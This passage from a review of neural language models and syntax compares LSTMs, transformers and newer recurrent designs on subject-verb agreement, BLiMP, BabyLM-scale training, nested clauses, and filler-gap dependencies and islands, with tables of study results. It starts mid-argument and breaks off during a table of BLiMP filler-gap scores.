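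The gap was much wider when the networks learned only to label the verb as singular or plural. Abnar and colleagues identified three possible advantages of the LSTM: reading words in order, applying the same function repeatedly, and having a limited memory. They added these to the transformer where they could. On the same averaged measure, a transformer that saw the whole beginning of the sentence at once scored 71.7%. One in which each word could draw only on earlier words scored 74.2%, and one that also reused its layers scored 80.6%. The LSTM, which has all three properties, scored 92.8%. The largest increase was between the layer-reusing transformer and the LSTM, which fits the memory explanation, but the two also differ in other ways, such as the LSTM's gates.

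The two experiments together suggest that the training task mattered more than the architecture. The transformer's accuracy was about 20 points higher after next-word training than after direct training on verb number, while the LSTM's was about one point higher. A network trained to predict every word gets feedback on the whole sentence, and the transformer seems to have benefited more from that feedback than the LSTM did.

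In the verb-labelling task, training the left-to-right transformer to reproduce an LSTM's output probabilities (knowledge distillation) raised its overall accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, close to the LSTM's 97.7%. In next-word training, distillation raised the larger transformer's accuracy from 91.9% to as much as 93.2% but did not help the smaller one. A transformer can therefore represent much of what the LSTM has learned about agreement, even if it is less likely to learn it from the text alone.

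### GPT and BERT against 125 LSTMs

Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, found that recurrent networks often kept the advantage they had with equal text even when transformers were trained on far more. They trained 125 LSTMs, with five layer sizes and five amounts of Wikipedia text from 2 to 80 million words, and compared them with two well-known transformers. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, had 110 million parameters and was trained on a billion words. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion.

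On the agreement constructions of Marvin and Linzen, GPT and BERT did no better than the LSTMs, or did worse, in seven of the ten conditions. BERT also scored below GPT in several conditions, though it was trained on three times as much text.

The LSTMs' accuracy was not high on the harder constructions. With at least 10 million words of training text, they got over 99% right when the verb stood next to its subject. With a relative clause such as "that the guards like" between subject and verb, accuracy reached only about 80%, and in clauses without "that", as in "the movies the security guard has are good", it levelled off at around 70%. They also had trouble with "the authors laugh and have books", which contains no distracting noun. Larger models trained on more text did better when the first verb phrase was longer, which is odd because the longer sentence puts the second verb further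 from its subject.

Three features of the comparison worked against the transformers or at least blurred the result:

- The count of seven includes ties. On the two simplest constructions the LSTMs were nearly perfect, so a transformer could hardly have beaten them.
- The LSTMs and transformers faced different verbs. Van Schijndel and colleagues replaced the original verbs with "is", "was", "has" and their plurals so that models trained on little text would know them. The transformer scores, which Thomas Wolf had published earlier, came from the original verbs. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had done far better with "is" and "are" than with "swims", so this change probably helped the LSTMs a good deal.
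- The scoring differed too. The LSTMs had to give the whole grammatical sentence the higher probability, while the transformers only had to rank the two verb forms.

The result for BERT depends heavily on how it is tested. BERT normally uses the words on both sides of a gap, but here it saw only the words before the verb, as GPT and the LSTMs did. Yoav Goldberg had reported much better scores for BERT when it could use both sides. Van Schijndel and colleagues reasonably object that this makes the task easier, because a gap at the end of a sentence can only be the main verb, so the model doesn't have to work out where the relative clause ends. But BERT rarely had to predict a word from only the preceding words in training, so its low score is weak evidence about transformers in general. GPT is a fairer comparison with the LSTMs because it was trained to read from left to right.

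They also estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every doubling of the text removes the same share of the remaining errors as the step from 20 to 40 million words had done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 30% errors, people make 15%, and each doubling removes 5% of the errors. Then the model needs $n$ doublings, where

$$0.30 \times 0.95^n = 0.15$$

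so $n$ is about 13.5, and 40 million words grow to nearly 500 billion. Their own estimates came out above 10 billion words for every construction on which the LSTMs still trailed people, and about 20 billion for agreement across an object relative clause with "that". GPT-2 XL, trained on perhaps 8 billion tokens, later did better than people on such pairs in the standard test. So the forecast for LSTMs was no guide to what a larger transformer would do.

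### A near tie on BLiMP

The models in the BLiMP study had more similar training text. The LSTM, tuned by Gulordava and colleagues, was trained on 83 million tokens of Wikipedia, and Transformer-XL on 103 million. The table shows the full comparison in percentage points.

| Phenomenon | LSTM | Transformer-XL | Difference (LSTM minus transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms | 89.1 | 78.2 | +10.9 |
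| Filler-gap dependencies | 73.9 | 66.6 | +7.3 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 80.1 | 76.0 | +4.1 |
| Argument structure | 73.2 | 69.5 | +3.7 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 85.4 | 83.0 | +2.4 |
| Binding | 73.5 | 74.7 | −1.2 |
| Island effects | 46.6 | 48.4 | −1.8 |
| Anaphor agreement | 91.7 | 94.1 | −2.4 |
| Negative polarity items | 51.7 | 55.2 | −3.5 |
| Control and raising | 67.0 | 71.5 | −4.5 |
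| Quantifiers | 64.5 | 69.3 | −4.8 |
| Ellipsis | 67.6 | 77.2 | −9.6 |
| Overall | 69.8 | 69.6 | +0.2 |

The LSTM scored higher on five phenomena and Transformer-XL on seven, but their overall scores were practically the same. The two models also tended to score low on the same paradigms, with a correlation of 0.9 across all 67, which Warstadt and colleagues think may come from their similar training text.

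The models also differed in depth and vocabulary. The LSTM had two layers, and Transformer-XL had 18. According to Warstadt and colleagues, Transformer-XL had access to parts of words, while the LSTM's vocabulary contained only whole words. The LSTM led on agreement even though many nouns with irregular plurals, such as "alumni", were missing from its vocabulary, which lowered its score on those nouns by about 5 points.

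Part of that lead probably comes from scoring whole sentences, though, which lowered Transformer-XL's results on both of these kinds of agreement. Distracting nouns also hurt Transformer-XL much less than the LSTM on this benchmark, the reverse of what Tran and colleagues found.

### Which rule a network learns from ambiguous examples

A benchmark score reflects both what a network tends to learn and what its training text happened to contain. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) separated the two by training small networks on artificial data that fit two different rules. In one task, the networks turned statements into questions, such as "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" This example fits both a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The rules give different results for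 "The dog that can swim will bark". The first rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence, gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" The second, which depends only on word order, gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

The training data had no questions made from sentences like this one, so both rules fit it perfectly. Petty and Frank then had the networks form such questions and checked whether the first word was right. The median transformer run got it right 0.03% of the time. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, scored 32.9% with one form of attention added.

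Recurrent networks had less of an advantage on the other three tasks. All the networks followed the word-order rule when negating sentences, and both families mostly followed it when changing past tense to present. In the fourth task, the networks had to work out who "himself" refers to in sentences like "The boy by the king sees himself". LSTMs without attention usually chose the boy correctly (a median of 65.8%), but GRUs and transformers usually chose the king, the nearest noun. Recurrent networks therefore often failed too, though less consistently than transformers.

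The networks differed in size (three layers of 128 units for the transformers, one layer of 256 for the rest), but the training task mattered more. In these experiments, one part of the network read the statement and another produced the answer, and only errors in the answer counted in training. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers on similar data with five different objectives. Only ordinary language modelling, in which the network also has to predict every word of the original statement, led to the structural rule on all five tasks. On English questions, these models averaged about 75% on the first word, with some runs reaching 100% and others falling well short. Training also had to continue long after the models had mastered the familiar sentences, an effect that Shikhar Murty and colleagues had reported in 2023.

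Changing the objective had the same effect on GRUs, so the benefit doesn't depend on attention. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a structural rule explains the data more simply when a model has to predict the whole sentence, even if the word-order rule is simpler for the one word that moves. They also found that a partly trained transformer contained both rules. Switching off some of its attention heads (the units that compute attention weights) raised its score on the new questions from 30% to 100%, and switching off a different set lowered it to 0%.

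*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) compared plain transformers, simple RNNs and LSTMs of about 200,000 parameters each, all trained as language models. Only the transformers mastered even the familiar kind of sentence. The recurrent networks probably failed because the answer repeats most of the statement, and a small fixed memory loses some of its words. Recurrent networks don't always fail at this, since Petty and Frank's did learn the familiar sentences. The plain transformers followed the structural rule on German questions and on passives but the word-order rule when changing tense. On English questions they usually put the right verb first but tended to complete the sentence according to the word-order rule.

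DuSell and Cotterell then gave the models a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. This structure suits nested phrases. The best of these models on English questions was a transformer, which assigned an average probability of 32% to the complete correct question. Earlier models had typically scored 0%. Its tense predictions still favored the word-order rule.

### Ten million words

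Interest in small training sets has grown since 2023 with the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best model on at most 10 or 100 million words. This is closer to the amount of language a child encounters. Most entrants use transformers. In *BABYHGRN*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024) asked whether recurrent networks would do better with so little text.

Five designs, each with between 300 and 360 million parameters, were trained on the same 10 million words with the same list of word pieces. Three were recent alternatives to the transformer that, like an LSTM, carry a fixed-size state from word to word: HGRN2, xLSTM (an updated LSTM) and Mamba. Each design was trained with four learning rates for five passes through the text, and the best checkpoint was kept.

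| Design | BLiMP | Extra grammar and question tests |
|---|---|---|
| HGRN2 | 67.1% | 55.7% |
| xLSTM | 64.7% | 56.7% |
| Mamba | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| Transformer | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| LSTM | 62.3% | 51.6% |

This is evidence for the newer recurrent designs, but the classic LSTM came last, so recurrence alone did not help. Every design also did best at the highest learning rate tried, so a higher one might have changed the ranking.

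The system that they entered in the competition scored much higher, and most of the improvement had nothing to do with recurrence. Haller and colleagues replaced the competition's text with a sample from the Pile, a large and varied collection, enlarged the model to a billion parameters, and finally trained a second copy partly on the predictions of the first. These are the BLiMP scores after each change, with the competition's two transformer baselines for comparison:

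| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| HGRN2 on the competition's text | 67.1% | 69.4% |
| HGRN2 on text from the Pile | 67.5% | 72.9% |
| Larger HGRN2 on text from the Pile | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| The same with distillation | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| BabyLlama (transformer) | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| LTG-BERT (transformer) | 60.6% | 69.2% |

BabyLlama, a transformer trained on 10 million words, partly by distillation, scored 69.8%. That is 7 points above the transformer in the matched test and nearly 3 above the best recurrent network there. How a small model is trained can therefore matter more than whether it is recurrent.

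The transformer in the matched test may also have been too big for its training text. Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, trained transformers of different depths on 100 million words, running each depth three times and choosing its learning rate separately. They also tested a looped transformer, which applies the same 12 layers four times, much like the Universal Transformer.

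| Transformer | Parameters | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 97 million | 75.2% |
| 24 layers | 180 million | 73.8% |
| 48 layers | 350 million | 70.8% |
| 12 layers, applied four times | 97 million | 76.2% |

The deeper models fitted their training text better but scored worse on grammar, which is a typical sign of overfitting. The 12-layer model scored 4.4 points higher than the 48-layer one, the same as HGRN2's lead over the transformer in the matched test. That transformer had 360 million parameters and was trained on only a tenth as much text, so a smaller one might well have closed much of the gap.

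The looped model, which reuses its layers, scored 5.4 points higher than the 48-layer model, which does the same amount of computation. It scored only about one point higher than the plain 12-layer model, and Hotta and colleagues found that, with three runs of each, this difference could be due to chance. So reusing layers is a good way to add computation without overfitting, but whether it directly improves grammar is still uncertain.

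*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews winning models from the competition's first three years. All are transformers, mostly variants that learn to fill in missing words. This is weak evidence about architecture, because few teams entered anything else. The review also includes an LSTM and a transformer trained on transcripts of conversations with children, and neither was reliable. The transformer formed questions by the structural rule more often (26% against 15%). On two tests of moved question words, the LSTM scored higher on one (49% to 31%) and the transformer on the other (69% to 21%).

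### What might explain the gaps

Tran and colleagues and Haller and colleagues each gave all their models the same vocabulary, so differences in vocabulary can't explain their results. Word pieces matter more for claims that transformers do better than recurrent networks, since the small GPT-2 models in the SyntaxGym study lost much of their advantage when they used whole words.

Tuning explains more of these results. The large LSTM scores of 2018 came after a search through dozens of versions, and transformers trained on the same 10 million words of BabyLM text score anywhere from about 61% to 70%. Few of the comparisons included a search wide enough to show that each design was at its best. The small LSTM advantage in the study by Abnar and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because it held at two sizes and against a transformer with better perplexity.

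The memory explanation has some support but not much. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, tested it by limiting the memory of small transformers. In some models, attention weakened steadily with distance, and in others a learned gate weakened it depending on the words in between. In some versions they relaxed these limits gradually during training, following a theory that children learn grammar well partly because their memory is limited at first. Models with a relaxed gate scored higher on BLiMP than models with fixed limits or none, but relaxing the distance limit did not improve scores. Tightening the gate during training gave lower scores than keeping it fixed. Bu and colleagues measured the models with fixed limits only at the end of training, which may have made them look slightly worse by comparison.

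The amount of training text probably explains why the overall ranking changed. Transformers do badly with very little text, as GPT-2 did on the smallest samples in the SyntaxGym study, and improve greatly with more. GPT-2 beat the LSTM by about 12 points on BLiMP after training on roughly a hundred times as much text. None of the comparisons here shows recurrent networks ahead with that much training text.

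GPT-2's higher score doesn't prove that the transformer is the better design for learning grammar from large amounts of text. Warstadt and colleagues point out that an LSTM trained on as much text might do as well, but such training is impractically slow because an LSTM has to process text one word at a time. HGRN2 and some versions of xLSTM can process a whole passage in parallel during training, so it is now much easier to compare the designs on equal amounts of text at large scale.

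## Agreement in nested clauses

In a sentence with a relative clause, both subjects can come before either verb. In 2021, transformers seemed unable to match each verb to its subject in some sentences of this kind that people could handle. A few years later, larger transformers that were first given a few examples did better than people on the same kind of sentence.

### Two agreements at once

In these sentences the bold words agree with each other, and so do the italic ones:

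- Short: The **keys** that the *man* *holds* **are** new.
- Long: The **keys** that the *man* near the cabinet *holds* **are** new.

The outer agreement ("keys … are") encloses the inner one ("man … holds"). The long sentence adds three words between the inner subject and its verb.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, expected networks to have trouble when the inner subject is far from its verb. They had examined the Italian LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained, along with 19 copies that started from different random values. Each network had 1,300 memory units, but only a handful carried a subject's number over a distance. Switching off just two of them reduced average accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun to the level of guessing. Other units tracked only the number of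 the latest noun. So if the outer subject takes up the few long-range units, the network cannot reliably keep the inner subject's number past "near the cabinet".

The original Italian network behaved as this account predicts. It made almost no errors when one agreement finished before the next began, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", so distance alone was not the problem. In long nested sentences whose two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb because it mostly favored the form that matched the outer subject.

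### Three extra words

A transformer can attend directly to "man" when it predicts "holds", so it might escape this limit. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) tested this on four sizes of GPT-2, alongside an English LSTM. The published version, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022), added two sizes of RoBERTa, a model related to BERT. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two verb forms and gave the models no instructions or examples.

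On short sentences, GPT-2 XL was close to perfect on both verbs. The smaller versions of GPT-2 did almost as well on the inner verb, but their error rates on the outer verb reached up to 20% when the two nouns differed in number. The LSTM's error rate on the outer verb was above 20% in every condition.

The result on the inner verb is less impressive than it looks, because in a short sentence the inner subject is right next to its verb, and a model that always matched the nearest noun would get it right every time. GPT-2 XL's score on the outer verb is better evidence of grammatical knowledge, because the nearest noun is the wrong one in that case.

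When "near the cabinet" was added, every version of GPT-2 fell below chance on the inner verb in one condition. All the models, including the LSTM, stayed above chance on the outer verb, although it is further from its subject. Having to keep track of a second agreement lowered accuracy more than distance did.

The failing condition had a plural outer subject, a singular inner subject and a plural noun in the added phrase. The table gives the inner verb that each of two simple shortcuts would produce, which shows why this condition is so hard.

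| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Match the first noun | Match the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key that the man near the cabinet | holds | holds | holds |
| The key that the man near the cabinets | holds | holds | hold |
| The keys that the man near the cabinet | holds | hold | holds |
| The keys that the man near the cabinets | holds | hold | hold |

Only in the last row do both shortcuts lead to the wrong verb.

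As with the language model of Linzen and colleagues, a score below chance means that the model is using number information from the wrong noun. The score is low enough that reversing the model's answers would make them fairly accurate. A general bias toward plural verbs can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 reliably chose the singular "holds" in short sentences.

No single shortcut explains the results either. If GPT-2 matched the verb to the first noun or the nearest one, it would also fail on the mirror image, "The key that the men near the cabinet", but it stayed above chance there. (The LSTM and RoBERTa failed on both.) Several influences seem to add up. The two plural nouns favour "hold", and so does the frequency of the form, since English uses it for the plural, the infinitive and sometimes a noun. GPT-2 seems to get the verb wrong only when all of these favour the wrong form.

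The outer noun has some effect even in short sentences. In relative clauses like "who the officer want", von der Malsburg and Padó found that a plural outer noun reduced the extra surprisal of the wrong verb by about 1 bit.

### The people in the comparison

The phrase "unlike humans" in the 2021 title refers to the earlier Italian study, in which Lakretz and colleagues also tested 61 psychology students in Milan. Each student read 540 sentences in two sessions on different days. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had a verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, most of which contained other kinds of error. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, and the students pressed a key when they noticed an error.

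The students had plenty of help with the task. The experimenters told them what kinds of errors to expect, and each session opened with 40 practice sentences. After every answer, the screen showed "Good!" or "Too bad…" in Italian. The sentences used only four main constructions and a small vocabulary, so the students saw the same patterns repeatedly.

Like the LSTM, the human participants made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. On the hardest sentences, with a long inner agreement and subjects of different number, they did better than chance, but only just (p = 0.028). Lakretz and colleagues acknowledge that people may differ from the LSTM only in degree. The LSTM can handle one long agreement and fails at two, while people might handle two and fail at three.

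There are other reasons to treat the comparison with the transformers carefully. The students read Italian, while GPT-2 was tested in English. Lakretz and colleagues also tested two Italian transformers, but these did worse than chance even on the outer verb of short sentences and were probably undertrained. The models also had a different task. They chose between two verb forms, while the students had to notice an error, and the study counted the errors they missed. A reader who tends to answer "correct" when unsure will miss more than half of them, so 50% is not quite the same baseline for people as for models.

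### A few examples first

Andrew Lampinen (2024) objected that the students had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. He gave similar sentences to the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla, a transformer from DeepMind, and put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. According to Lappin's summary of the results, with two examples the smaller model did at least as well as people and better on the more complex sentences, while the larger model did better than people on almost every structure. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen points out that two examples gave the models less information than the students had received.

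Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and, Millière reports, found that even after the practice block people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. The published human scores therefore come from people who had become used to the sentences during the experiment. Without that experience, they might have performed much more like the models.

The two studies used different models as well as different examples. Chinchilla is far larger than GPT-2 and was trained on far more text. But size alone doesn't seem to be enough, because GPT-3 is even larger and Millière notes that it also failed to beat chance on the long sentences.

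### Did the examples reveal the ability or supply it?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that the models already had the ability but the first test failed to show it. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so a competent system may still fail a particular test because of something else, which they call an auxiliary factor. For example, an animal that can recognise itself may not react to its reflection because it doesn't care about the mark on its face. In Lakretz's test, the auxiliary factor would be the lack of any sign of what the task was. Ordinary text contains the same kind of agreement errors, and a few correct sentences make it more likely that the next one will be correct too.

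The opposing view is that the model got the answer from the examples, since transformers can pick up a pattern from their prompt and continue it (in-context learning). If so, the score without examples better measures what a model learned about English from its training text. Michaelov and Arnett cite the same paper by Lampinen as evidence that even Chinchilla often fails on harder grammatical tasks, and suggest that models may be learning narrow rules or increasingly complicated shortcuts.

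The two sentences in the prompt more likely led Chinchilla to favor one rule it already had over another than taught it a rule of English from scratch. Ahuja and colleagues found two such competing rules side by side in a small transformer. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the examples can only bring out something that training had already made possible. But if a model needs a cue before it uses the right rule, that rule is not its default, and Lakretz's result still describes what GPT-2 does with unprompted text.

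The contrast with people isn't justified. If examples can cue a model, then practice and hundreds of feedback messages can cue a student, so either both scores show ability or neither does.

Researchers also disagree about whether a language model can have a competence that its behaviour fails to show. Linguists attribute people's trouble with nested clauses to limited working memory, which leaves the underlying grammar intact. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that this explanation has no counterpart in current models, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle such sentences. Lampinen's result does not directly answer this argument, because it came from giving models examples rather than more time or memory. Better evidence comes from models that can write out intermediate reasoning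 before they reply, and it shows that extra computation does change the behaviour of some models. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested such models on doubly nested sentences with and without this reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 61 points in one 7-billion-parameter model and by 33 in a 4-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 27 in a very small one.

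Lappin, following work by Oh and Linzen (2025), says large models now outdo people here because they have perfect access to everything earlier in the sentence, whereas people forget. That explains why a transformer can do better than people, but GPT-2 had the same access and still chose the wrong verb. A model also has to work out which noun the verb agrees with.

Research on the inside of models may eventually show how they choose the verb form. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) examined Pythia-70m, a transformer with 70 million parameters, and found a unit that tracks the grammatical number of the noun inside the relative clause. Unexpectedly, the model did not use this unit for the outer agreement in sentences like the short example above. In preliminary experiments, a different unit seemed to handle outer agreement across another kind of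 relative clause. These results fit a collection of separate mechanisms better than one general rule, but they come from a single very small model.

### Tests that leave out the examples

To find out whether the examples in a prompt give the answer away, Amouyal and colleagues gave 31 models examples that showed the format of the task but used other kinds of sentence. The models then answered questions about doubly nested sentences, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like?" People took the same test after only two practice items, and each answered a single question with five seconds to reply.

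| | Correct on doubly nested sentences |
|---|---|
| People | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98% |
| o3 | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% |
| Llama, 90 billion parameters | 88% |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 66% |
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | 35% |

The strongest models didn't need to see the structure first, which supports the view that models can have the ability without a hint. The low human score also fits Lampinen's finding that people do badly without practice. But the question is easier than it looks, because it always concerns the innermost clause. "The teacher that the student liked" is an unbroken stretch of the sentence, so a model can answer without working out who called or who sat. The test also measures understanding rather than agreement, and most of the models have had training beyond predicting text.

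Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models about every noun in sentences with up to six levels of nesting. Half of the 360 sentences were plausible, and the other half had the same structure but made no sense, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The accuracy of three models answering without extended reasoning (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) fell from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. Plausibility made little difference at one or two levels. From the third level on, the models did better on the plausible sentences, and the average gap passed 9 points by the sixth, so they seem to have relied more on meaning as the structure got harder.

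Part of that decline has causes other than grammar. Some questions asked for a whole chain of events, such as what led to the dog's action, and these become longer and more awkward with each added clause. The models date from early 2025 or before, and versions that reasoned before answering did better. The human comparison was only a pilot with 24 volunteers, who saw nothing nested deeper than four levels, and plausibility sometimes helped and sometimes hurt their performance.

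## Questions, gaps and islands

Agreement links two words that are both present in the sentence, whereas a question links a word to an empty position. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the verb "devoured" needs an object but none follows it, and speakers understand "what" as the thing the lion ate. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Neither can occur without the other. "I know that the lion devoured at sunrise" is ungrammatical because it has a gap but no filler, and "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise" is ungrammatical because it has a filler but no gap.

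The filler can be several clauses away from its gap, as in "I know who the footman believed the countess offended". But some parts of a sentence cannot contain the gap at all. The linguist John Robert Ross called them islands in 1967. Three of the best-known kinds are:

- **Adjunct islands**, clauses that add a time or a reason: "I know what the keeper fainted after the lion devoured".
- **Complex noun phrase islands**, nouns with a clause of their own: "I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted".
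- **Wh-islands**, clauses that begin with a word such as "whether": "I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted".

All three examples have a filler and a gap, and a listener can more or less work out what they mean, but English speakers reject them.

Islands matter to linguists because it is hard to see how children learn them. Nobody tells a child which questions are impossible, and the questions a child does hear would also fit a grammar in which gaps can go anywhere. Yet children are sensitive to some islands by the age of three, according to experiments reviewed in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026). Many linguists conclude that people are born with something that rules out the other grammars. This reasoning, that speakers know more than their input could have taught them, is called an argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Researchers can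 test it with language models. If a network with no built-in grammar learns islands from about as many words as a child hears, then the input contained enough evidence to learn them.

### The licensing interaction

In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), Wilcox, Levy and colleagues wrote each test sentence in four versions, with and without a filler and with and without a gap. They measured surprisal just after the position where the gap is or would have been. The table gives invented surprisals, in bits, for "at sunrise". The last column gives surprisals for the same sentences with "the keeper fainted after" inserted before "the lion", which puts the verb inside an adjunct island.

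| Version | Sentence | Outside an island | Inside an island |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no filler, no gap | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| B: filler, no gap | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| C: no filler, gap | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| D: filler and gap | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise | 10.0 | 15.0 |

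The licensing interaction combines the four:

$$I = (S_B - S_A) - (S_D - S_C)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the filler when there is no gap. It should be positive, because a model that has read "what" predicts a gap, so a sentence without one is more surprising. The second bracket is the effect of the filler when there is a gap, and it should be negative, because "what" makes the missing object less surprising. Outside the island, the interaction is $(10 - 8) - (10 - 15) = 7$ bits. A model that had not learned the connection between fillers and gaps would score about zero.

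Inside the island, a filler cannot be linked to a gap, so "what" should make little difference to either pair. Here the interaction is $(9.5 - 9) - (15 - 16) = 1.5$ bits, and the drop from 7 to 1.5 is the island effect. Versions A and C each rise by 1 bit because the longer sentences are harder to predict even without a filler. This increase cancels because each bracket compares two sentences of the same length.

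### Which islands the models learned

Wilcox and colleagues tested two LSTMs already used in work on agreement, Google's large one and a smaller one tuned by Gulordava and colleagues. Both showed a clear interaction for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition, and up to 12 extra words between filler and gap barely weakened it. Adding a second gap, as in "I know what devoured at sunrise", reduced the interaction, so the networks had also learned that one filler normally goes with one gap. A 5-gram model showed no interaction at all on the basic tests.

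They counted an island as learned if the interaction was significantly smaller inside it than outside. By that standard, both LSTMs had learned adjunct islands and most complex noun phrase islands, and Google's had also learned wh-islands. The smaller LSTM's result on wh-islands was less clear because it treated ordinary clauses beginning with "that" as partial islands. Neither had learned that a gap is bad in a phrase attached to the subject ("I know who the painting by fetched a high price") but fine in one attached to the object. Google's LSTM accepted gaps in both positions, while the smaller one disfavored them in both.

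A later paper extended the test to GPT-2, GPT-3 and seven kinds of island. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, found a significant island effect in 24 of 28 cases:

| Island | Ungrammatical example | Smaller LSTM | Google LSTM | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | I know what the man bought the painting and | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
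| Adjunct | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex noun phrase | I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wh | I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Left branch | I know how expensive you bought car last week | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subject | I know who the painting by fetched a high price | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
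| Sentential subject | I know who for the seniors to defeat will be trivial | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The significant effects ranged from 2.6 to 9.3 bits. Coordination islands gave the largest.

A network might fail to link "what" to a gap inside an island simply because it loses track of everything in complicated sentences. A control experiment tested this using pronoun gender. After "The actress said they insulted", a model should favor "her performance" over "his performance". If islands blocked all information, this preference should weaken after "The actress got mad after they insulted", where the pronoun is inside an island. It did not weaken in any type of island except possibly left branch islands, where the control could not be run. So the networks had learned something specific to fillers and gaps.

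The models also followed some structural limits on linking fillers to gaps outside islands. The filler "who" inside "The fact that the reporter knows who…" can be linked to a gap within the clause that it opens but not to one in the main clause, and the interaction was smaller for main-clause gaps in all four neural models. The interaction persisted through up to five levels of clauses, although it weakened with depth. Such deeply embedded sentences are very rare in children's input. A collection of about 100,000 sentences from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children, contains only nine with four levels of embedded clause.

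The smaller LSTM's training text amounts to roughly eight years of language at 30,000 words a day, so Wilcox, Futrell and Levy concluded that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fails for islands. The argument needs the premise that no general-purpose learner would arrive at the right rules, and they considered the networks counterexamples to it, without claiming that networks learn the way children do. They also acknowledged that the same islands recur in unrelated languages, which might still be evidence for something innate.

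Their standard for learning is fairly weak, since the interaction only has to shrink on average, not reach zero. This is defensible because people's judgments of islands are also a matter of degree, but a model can pass while still partly linking fillers to gaps where no link is possible.

### The same network on BLiMP

The results on BLiMP look quite different, and the comparison is unusually direct because Warstadt and colleagues tested the same smaller LSTM. The table shows how often the LSTM gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair, next to its result on the 2×2 test for the corresponding island.

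| Island | BLiMP pair (grammatical option first) | LSTM | People | Island effect in the 2×2 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure? / Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory? | 71% | 91% | Yes |
| Adjunct | Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy? / Who has Colleen aggravated Judy before kissing? | 67% | 94% | Yes |
| Complex noun phrase | Who hadn't some driver who would fire Jennifer's colleague embarrassed? / The same words, reordered to put the gap after "fire" | 47% | 80% | Yes |
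| Wh | What could Alan discover he has run around? / What could Alan discover who has run around? | 47% | 73% | Yes |
| Left branch | Whose hat should Tonya wear? / Whose should Tonya wear hat? | 36% | 99% | Yes |
| Sentential subject | Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed? / Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain? | 43% | 61% | No |

The LSTM did no better than guessing on BLiMP for three islands where the 2×2 test found an effect. GPT-2's results were also uneven, with 91% of the adjunct pairs right but 35% of the sentential subject pairs. Humans scored only 61% on the sentential subject pairs, so these may not be very clear cases.

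Ordinary filler-gap pairs in BLiMP show one way the two methods can give different results. In four of the seven paradigms, the model must choose between "that" and a word like "who". "That" is correct in the two paradigms where the sentence has no gap, and "who" is correct in the two where there is a gap.

| Pair (grammatical option first) | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
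| Danielle finds out that / who many organizations have alarmed Chad | 83% | 97% | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| The same type with a relative clause in between | 81% | 97% | 91% | 94% | 92% |
| Nina has learned who / that most men sound like | 18% | 43% | 42% | 56% | 77% |
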